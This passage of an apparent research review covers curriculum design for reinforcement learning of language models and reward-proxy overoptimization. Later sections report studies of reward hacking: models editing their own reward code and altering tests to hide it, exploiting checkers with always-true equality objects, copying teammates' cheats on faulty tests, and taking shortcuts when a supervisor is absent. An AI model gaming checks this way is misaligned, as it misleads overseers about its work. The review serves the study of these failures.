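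Zhang and colleagues measured how long the two Qwen models took to reach fixed accuracy targets on mathematics benchmarks. SPEED was 3.3 times as fast as the baselines on average, ranging from 1.1 to 6.1 times. Both extremes came from the 7B model trained on the DeepScaleR dataset. SPEED cut the time to reach 18% on AIME from 9.7 hours with RLOO, a plain policy gradient method, to 1.6 hours. It cut the time to reach 45% on held-out DAPO problems only from 17.1 hours with the DAPO method to 15.1 hours. The paper carries a September 2025 notice that its authors are investigating an issue and that the results may change.

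A gentler option is to keep every problem in the batch and change how many attempts each one gets. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) start with a few attempts per problem and then, over several rounds, give more to the problems with the highest reward variance. Standard training needed up to 2.3 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy in mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.49 times as many to reach the same coding score with Qwen3-8B. But hard problems can still contribute nothing to an update. If the first round has four attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.05 shows no variance 81% of the time, so it is unlikely to get more attempts.

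Success rates are only an indirect measure of how much a problem teaches. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, train a second, smaller language model, the curator, to choose problems by how much the main model improves after training on them. At each step, the method draws a random set of candidates, and the curator scores them. Higher-scoring candidates are more likely to enter the training batch. The main model attempts the chosen problems and updates its policy. The method then estimates each problem's contribution by averaging

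(new probability of the answer / old probability) × advantage

over the attempts. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, so that its advantage is 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. If the update makes the correct answer 20% likelier and each wrong answer 5% less likely, the average is (1.2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.95 × 0.25) / 4, or about 0.05. If the update changes none of these probabilities, the average is zero. Dividing by the problem's chance of selection corrects for the fact that the method only gets feedback on problems it has chosen. Finally, the curator updates its scores to favor the problems that contributed most.

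Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this method and three alternatives. Uniform sampling chooses problems at random, SEC chooses among difficulty groups that people have defined, and PCL favors problems with a predicted success rate near 50%. The table gives the best score, in percent, within the first 100 training steps:

| Benchmark | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
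| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Actor-Curator did best on every benchmark except MATH500, where uniform sampling did best, and it increased training time by about 9%. The AIME result is weak evidence, since the difference is nine correct answers out of 30 instead of seven. PCL did worse than uniform sampling on three of the five benchmarks, so aiming for medium difficulty evidently isn't enough. The curator began with easier problems and gradually chose harder ones without any difficulty labels.

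One possible reason is that a batch of suitably difficult problems may contain too many of the same kind. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to group similar problems into a tree, with broad types near the top and individual problems at the bottom. The method maintains an estimate of each problem's reward variance and of that estimate's uncertainty. To fill each place in a batch, it starts at the top, draws a random value for each branch from these estimates, and follows the branch with the highest value, repeating this until it reaches a problem.

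After the model attempts a problem, the method updates its estimates for that problem and for the groups above it. If the result is two standard deviations from the expected result, the method reduces the weight of earlier evidence by 98%. Estimates also become more uncertain when a problem goes unused for a long time, which makes the method more likely to return to it.

McKenzie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. The share of problems with mixed outcomes was roughly 40% higher than under uniform sampling. DAPO's approach raised that share to 100% but took much longer. No method had the best final score on every benchmark. The tree method did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions far from the training data, but did worse on several English mathematics benchmarks.

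Robotics researchers apply the same idea to goals instead of problems. In *TEACH*, Chaudhary and Behera (2026) keep a pass-or-fail reward for reaching a target position and choose the goals on which the agent's value estimates have varied most over recent steps. They report better performance than earlier curricula across 11 manipulation and maze tasks. Minimax-regret training instead favors tasks on which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return.

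### When reweighting changes the optimum

A curriculum leaves the reward for each task alone, but it does change the objective for the whole set of tasks. If Jᵢ(π) is policy π's success rate on task i, the original objective is

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + …

where each weight wᵢ is the task's share of the intended mix. A curriculum replaces these weights with others that vary over time. Suppose the intended mix is half easy problems and half hard ones, while the curriculum uses 80% easy problems:

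| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Intended objective | Curriculum's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 80% |
| Policy B | 75% | 45% | 60% | 69% |
| Policy C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the model can learn policy C, the weights don't affect the optimum, because C is the best policy on every task. If the model is too small for C and has to give up some skill on easy problems to solve more hard ones, the curriculum favors A, although the designer would prefer B. If the weight on hard problems stays at zero, C only ties with a policy that solves every easy problem and no hard ones.

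Zhang and colleagues prove that training with SPEED and RLOO implicitly maximizes the average of Φ(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i and Φ is an increasing function. This average is highest when every success rate is 1, so they conclude that SPEED doesn't sacrifice the original objective. That is correct if the model can solve every problem, but otherwise, unless Φ is a straight line, its average may rank two imperfect policies differently from their average success rates.

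Skipping an unsolved problem does no harm at the time, since it gives no gradient under a binary reward. But the problem must be tried again later, as it is whenever SPEED redraws it. A developer who deletes all unsolved problems before training permanently sets their weights to zero.

McKenzie and colleagues found signs that the weights matter in practice. They built a variant that favors training problems resembling a chosen benchmark. Targeting AIME 2024 improved scores on similar English competition problems, while targeting the full mix of benchmarks improved scores on Chinese ones. The two versions nevertheless had similar reward variance and accuracy on the training set. DAPO's approach did poorly on the less common kinds of problem, probably because it fills each batch with the first problems that qualify and discards the surplus. These experiments show that the choice of tasks affects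 what a model learns in a training run of ordinary length. Longer training might narrow the differences, so the experiments don't show that the abilities compete for capacity.

Giving too much weight to some starting points within a single task can also hurt performance. In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026), a simulated robot began some episodes partway through a task to practice the later steps. The method worked well when these partway starts made up 30% of episodes, but performance dropped sharply at 50%. In failed runs, the robot completed the practice steps about as often as in successful runs but couldn't do the whole task from its normal starting position. The paper's tentative explanation is that the robot learned specialized ways of doing each step that didn't fit together.

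### Restoring the full set of tasks

Some methods accept a biased objective at first and remove the bias later. *VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) does this with a curriculum that needs no checker to judge difficulty. It ranks the problems in each batch by the model's confidence, calculated from the model's uncertainty about each next token, and trains only on the fraction β with the highest confidence. This fraction rises linearly from 0.2 to 1 over the training run, so a batch of 128 problems supplies 26 at the start, 77 halfway through and all 128 at the end.

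If L is the training objective on all the problems and L_β is the objective on the selected ones, then

|L − L_β| ≤ 2M(1 − β)

where M is the largest absolute value the objective can take on any one problem. At β = 0.2 the limit is 1.6M. This is a weak guarantee, since the two objectives could never differ by more than 2M anyway, but the limit falls to zero as β reaches 1. The result holds even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to difficulty, because it depends only on restoring the full set.

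In exchange for this bias, Cai and Sugiyama aim for a less noisy gradient. They show that its variance is

(σ² + V)/β + ((1 − β)/β) × ‖∇L_β‖²

Here σ² is the variation between attempts at the same problem, V is the variation between problems, and the last term comes from leaving problems out. Early in training, σ² and V were 20% to 45% lower among the selected problems than in the full set. But the formula divides them by β = 0.2, which multiplies them by five, so their contribution was 2.75 to 4 times as large as with the full set. Cai and Sugiyama acknowledge that their measurements don't establish a general reduction in total variance. The curriculum may therefore work for some other reason.

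It did improve results. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with a correct checker:

| Model | No curriculum | Best of three other curricula | VI-CuRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 32.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 40.2% | 43.0% |

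For the largest model, all three of the other curricula did worse than no curriculum.

Restoring the full set mattered most when Cai and Sugiyama replaced the checker with a reward for confident answers, whether or not they were correct. They compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Share of problems in training | Accuracy at step 313 | Accuracy at step 626 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All problems throughout | 4.8% | 2.6% |
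| Most confident 20% throughout | 30.2% | 7.8% |
| Rising share (VI-CuRL) | 31.7% | 32.5% |

The fixed filter looked almost as good halfway through, so a shorter experiment would have missed its collapse. In a separate test with the DeepSeek model, accuracy was 47.5% with randomly selected problems, 47.4% with no curriculum, and 56.0% with VI-CuRL, so the benefit came from which problems VI-CuRL selected. Restoring every problem can't correct the reward, though. The full objective still rewards confidence, and the researchers only hoped that correctness would come with it.

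The schedule also affects how much the model learns from hard problems. The least confident fifth of each batch enters only in the last quarter of training, as β rises from 0.8 to 1. The objective is then close to the original, but the model may have too little time left to learn from those problems. A developer could reach β = 1 earlier and train longer on the full set, though training might be less stable.

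### Curricula built from gameable tasks

The favorable case also depends on each task rewarding the right behavior. If a model can pass the easy tasks by cheating, a curriculum that starts with them trains it to cheat. Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such a curriculum in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They first rewarded a language model for agreeing with users' political views, then for flattering them about their work, and then for altering a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete.

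The researchers then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials. The first model did so in only 0.14% of trials, but its training had never directly rewarded this behavior. Retraining it not to flatter users made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

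More recent experiments found much larger effects between tasks that are closer in difficulty. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. The model's role was to find exploits, so these figures may overstate what happens in ordinary training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that reward hacking spreads beyond the setting where a model learns it.

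In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat in a small testbed and then also cheated on two public sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less often on LeetCode, whose harder problems also make cheating harder. In the original testbed, the true reward stopped rising or fell around when cheating began.

Ordinary training on reasoning tasks may have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models before and after such training, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, and found that the later versions exploited flaws in new tasks more often. This result is harder to interpret because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat. The later models may have learned to cheat from flawed training tasks, or they may have become more capable and generalized from honest problem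 solving.

Early tasks can teach an unhelpful habit even without cheating. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested groups of language-model agents in a game where they earned tokens by contributing to a common pool. Groups with no preparation earned 211.7 tokens on average, while those that first played a full curriculum of other games earned 153.6 and stopped cooperating sooner. Groups that first played the same kinds of games in scrambled order earned 182.0. Groups that first played a single closely related game earned 199.0, but with 30 runs per condition, chance could explain the difference between them and the unprepared groups.

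The order of tasks also affects when reward hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) simulates hacking before training to compare curricula. Across eight curricula for coding, its predictions of when hacking would start had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the actual times. The four curricula chosen with the simulator delayed hacking, and the models trained on them wrote 4.7% more correct programs without hacking than those trained on the four baselines. Part of that gain may come from longer training, since the comparison stopped each run when hacking began.

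Delaying the exploit leaves it in the tasks, so developers also have to repair the tasks. During the development of *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents found the official fix for a bug in a project's version history, or copied the missing function from a leftover build folder. The developers removed these histories and copies, and restored the original test files before scoring so that an agent couldn't pass by changing them. They found these exploits by reviewing what the agents did in training and evaluation, so the repairs cover only loopholes the agents had already used.

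## How far proxies drift from the intended objective as optimization increases

Developers can fix a loophole only after someone notices it. People who distrust easy proxies expect optimization to find loopholes nobody has noticed, and to find more of them as systems become more capable.

### Why ease of measurement can be a warning sign

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this worry in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning tries many things and keeps what scores well, so it works best for goals with quick, measurable feedback. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Christiano expects people to build proxies for what they care about and patch them as problems appear, until systems become so good at pursuing the proxies that the patches are no longer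 enough. On this view, ease of measurement is a warning sign because systems are likely to pursue what is easy to measure at the expense of whatever the measure leaves out.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized the argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the proxy depends on only some of the attributes that matter, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. They showed that optimizing the proxy can make outcomes arbitrarily bad under the true objective if each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit and takes more resources than the last.

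Suppose a system divides 10 units of effort between a measured attribute a and an unmeasured attribute b, and the intended objective is ln a + ln b. An even split gives 3.22. If the proxy is ln a alone, the system keeps shifting effort toward a. At a = 9 the intended objective is 2.20, and at a = 9.99 it is −2.30. The last shift raises the proxy by only 0.10 but lowers the intended objective by 4.50. The loss has no limit here because ln b has no lower limit, but it would be moderate if neglecting b could do only moderate harm.

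### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize in any way at all. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two rewards. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

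Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under the first reward and lower it under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, even if two policies have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. But if the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

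The main theorem generalizes this failure. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and equivalent rewards rank all the policies the same way. A set of policies contains an open set if, roughly, it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the current state, meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best, which means that considering only policies that already score well doesn't avoid the problem.

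The pass-rate and binary rewards for code show why the theorem holds. Both give 1 to a perfect program and 0 to one that fails every test. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward. A policy that writes a perfect program half the time, and otherwise writes one that fails every test, averages 0.5 under both. It therefore ranks below the nine-out-of-ten program under the pass-rate reward and above it under the binary reward, as would a policy with any other chance of a perfect program between 0% and 90%. Two rewards can avoid this conflict only if they place every policy at the same relative point between the worst and the best, in which case they rank all policies identically. The proof for stationary policies takes more work, but it also relies on returns being weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each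 state.

Potential-based shaping is one of the exceptions, since a shaped reward is equivalent to the original. Most other bonuses are hackable even where they leave the best policy unchanged. In the one-way corridor described earlier, a flat bonus of 0.5 per forward step doesn't change the best policy. But with the bonus, walking to state 2 and stopping there earns 0.95, while waiting ten steps and then walking to the goal earns about 0.75, so a policy that never reaches the goal ranks above one that reaches it late.

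Skalse and colleagues also found that unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. If they did, every non-trivial reward would rank the policies either in one order or in its exact reverse. When they don't, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. The policies that never act at random form a finite set, so the result can apply to them. It is little help for a language model, which samples its outputs and whose probabilities change gradually during training.

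Under this very strict definition, a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in true return is tiny or training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They caution that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a more modest guarantee, that the best policy under its repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy.

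### The rise and fall of the true objective

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not when training will find it. The intended objective often rises at first, because the easiest ways to raise a reasonable proxy, such as answering the question the user asked, usually serve the intended objective too. Once the policy has used these up, further gains in the proxy increasingly come from cases where the two differ. Researchers call the resulting decline in the intended objective overoptimization, or an instance of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

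In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton fitted curves to this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the ground truth and trained other reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, which grows as the policy's outputs become less typical of the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in ground truth reward fitted

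d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it fitted d(α − β ln d), where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25, and the gain is gone at d = 5. In best-of-N sampling, d = 2.5 corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs, and d = 5 to choosing the best of about 200 billion. Nobody would reach the second point by sampling, but reinforcement learning can move a policy that far. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

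In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods such as DPO, which train a language model directly on preferences, without a separately trained reward model. The decline can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed, so a curve fitted to the early part of such a run would give a developer no warning. Not every proxy causes a decline. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote proxies for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

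### Why the turn happens and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimizing a proxy can eventually lower the true return. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Since the return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face, which may lower the true return.

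Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and staying idle. The proxy rewards these with 3, 2 and 0, while their true values are 2, 3 and 0. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training follows the steepest path:

| Stage | Kitchen | Bedroom | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
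| Idle time runs out | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Best policy under the proxy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

While the robot still has idle time, it can raise both the proxy reward and the true reward by cleaning more. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by taking time away from the bedroom, which lowers the true reward.

The angle between the two rewards measures how much they differ, after removing the parts of each reward that can't affect how policies rank. At zero, they rank all policies the same way, and here the angle is about 38°. If the angle is below 90° and the starting policy isn't already on a face, the first stretch of steepest ascent on the proxy always raises the true reward. The true reward may start to fall each time the ascent reaches a new face, but this is less likely when the angle is small.

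This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but can put a limit θ on the angle. Training should stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the gain per unit of distance falls to 33% of its steepest value once idle time runs out. If θ is 38°, sin θ is 0.62, so training stops there, with a true reward of 2.4. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15° would use sin 15°, or 0.26, continue to the end and get 2.0. The rule can also stop training too early when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping would have given a reward of 2.6 when 3.0 was available.

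Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In each run, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies increasingly far from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

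These proxies were random blends rather than designed ones, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The early-stopping rule would be difficult to apply to a language model because it needs the policy's visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment. If the true angle exceeds θ, the result can be as bad as without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments or from how the designer learned the proxy. They recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

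### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

A designer can instead keep training but prepare for many possible true rewards at once. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The definition assumes that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the situations and actions produced by a reference policy that behaves acceptably. Outside those situations and actions, the proxy may be wrong by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

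Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, ORPO, maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. They prove that the true return improves on the reference policy's by at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

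with rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. P is the gain in the proxy, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in what they do and where.

With r = 0.9, P = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.46. If the policy has to move much further from the reference to get the same proxy gain, so that D = 5, the guarantee shrinks to 0.03. With r = 0.4 and D = 2, the guarantee is −0.52, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The same proxy gain can therefore accompany an improvement or a decline, depending on how far the policy had to move to get it.

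The researchers compared the methods on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and language model training. The pandemic proxy, for example, left out political costs that had a large weight in the true reward. The robust policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO, and their true returns were competitive. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the method optimizes worst-case return. The competitive true returns are more useful evidence, since they suggest that the extra caution didn't reduce performance much in these settings.

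A variant for designers who know which features matter, but not their weights, did best when the worst case used only those features. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features it had never seen. The general method's guarantee covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows, and some trained policies did things it never does. More thorough training of the network that detects unfamiliar behavior made this rarer in some environments, even under ORPO. There is also no established way to choose r. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

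### Why capability matters

An imperfect proxy might do no harm if the learner is weak. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophic results come from competence. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and stay there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward would rearrange the world to suit it, and very few arrangements of the world are good for people.

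They ask how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward before a fully capable agent can safely maximize it. For the average true reward to stay above a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(V, B)

bits of information about the true reward. B is slightly above the average true reward that results from maximizing the best unrelated reward. KL(V, B) measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and B. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. It enters because the designer can't just describe one safe outcome, which may turn out to be impossible. The proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be within reach.

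With V = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes and easy to supply. If p is one in 10¹⁵, it needs about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information needed to be prohibitive in complex environments. They estimate that describing one complete outcome for a company's coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. These are rough guesses, and their conclusion depends heavily on them.

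The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. An extended version lets outcomes in the same group share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would stay about as large. But a reward model that generalized well between very different outcomes would violate both assumptions. The theory also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and Marklund and colleagues consider updating it during use a promising alternative.

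The same model also supports limited optimization. With any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy optimized to some level does better than the best policy chosen without information. This requires only that the policies that look equally promising without information sometimes differ in true value. The proof doesn't show how to find that level of optimization.

### Language models that settle for the wrong strategy

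Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, to test how optimization affects language models. Several of the games have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

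GPT-5-mini, a model from 2025, stepped back and forth over one arrow tile without any training on the game. It continued even after its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden reward of 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini. The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of the failures might reflect confusion about the task. When the researchers told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which is still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without that instruction.

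They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the other game in the table, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalizes it.

| Game and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
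| Absent Supervisor, 14B | about 40 | about 25 |

Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap, so the gap came from training. But the intended reward didn't follow the usual pattern of rising and then falling. In Absent Supervisor, the larger model did better on both rewards. The gap arose because the models found a rewarded shortcut almost immediately and never discovered the intended behavior, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

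Several standard remedies failed. The researchers tried crediting individual steps, giving the model a longer memory of its own moves, and prompting it to explore. The exploration prompt delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for varied outputs changed little, and a bonus ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. The budget ran out before the 14B models had finished training on these two games, so longer runs might have ended differently.

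### A model that learns to predict its checker

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the model could exploit in three ways. For example, a program could return an object whose equality check always returns true. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, as the ground truth.

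The pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At regular intervals, the researchers also showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the checker would accept it, and how it might exploit the checker. Two other language models scored its answers. These abilities appeared in order:

| Training step | Development |
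| --- | --- |
| 27 | The model assesses whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | It predicts whether the checker will accept the solution |
| About 100 | The true pass rate peaks |
| 103 | It identifies ways to exploit the checker |
| 164 | At least 25% of its solutions are hacks, and the rate stays there |

The true pass rate was therefore falling long before hacking became common. During that time, the model wrote more programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests. A developer who watched only for blatant cheating would have reacted about 60 steps too late.

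The answers to these questions gave an earlier warning. Some versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on all three abilities, and twenty steps later they hacked 37% of the time. Versions that scored low but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time were hacking only 25% of the time after the same number of steps. About a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questions revealed didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

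At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one. When they switched to the complete tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to exploit the original checker barely changed. After 80 steps of training with the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

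Removing the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activations lowered hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy. This supports the idea that the knowledge helps cause the hacking, though the intervention also increased ordinary failures. The researchers built the loopholes deliberately, and real ones may be harder to find. The timings apply to this model and these tests, so another developer couldn't assume that step 100 is safe.

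### Frontier models that copy a cheat

The most recent evidence on frontier models involves no training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

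When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests was accepted. The rate was 94% once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

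The models differed greatly. The table shows how often agents cheated with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test accepted. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

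Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, went on to cheat. Agents can still learn a method that works on the test from a rejected cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

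Cheating partly carried over to new problems. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. Among those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% did, even though the second problem's record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the cheating rate was 39%. In the large networks, where no submission carried an acceptance label, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

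Vaid's results show that a model's rate of cheating when it works alone can be a poor guide to its behavior in a team, even though its weights are the same. They don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task contained a test that honest code couldn't pass.

### Can a proxy be sound for a short run?

Defenders of easy proxies can accept most of this evidence and still argue that drift depends on how hard and how long one optimizes. The geometric account supports them, since early training raises the true reward whenever the angle is below 90°. The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues also supports them, since stopping near step 100 would have avoided the decline. A proxy can also beat the ground truth reward early in training, and some reward errors help. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues is compatible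 with this argument because it covers all possible changes of policy, and they name limited optimization as a way to prevent hacking.

It is hard to know when to stop optimizing. In the coding experiment, the proxy score kept rising after the true score peaked, and only the complete tests revealed that peak. A developer who can run such tests even occasionally can train on the proxy and stop when the true score falls. Someone who designs rewards by trial and error likewise needs a separate measure of success. Without one, the developer has to guess how good the proxy is. The 10% to 44% loss under Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives some idea of how much a developer can lose by guessing cautiously, even when the guess is correct.

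The length of training that is safe may differ between models. The models in Boat Race found the shortcut almost at once, so stopping earlier would only have produced less capable agents that still used it. More capable models may find exploits sooner, which would shorten the safe period while their other abilities make longer training attractive.

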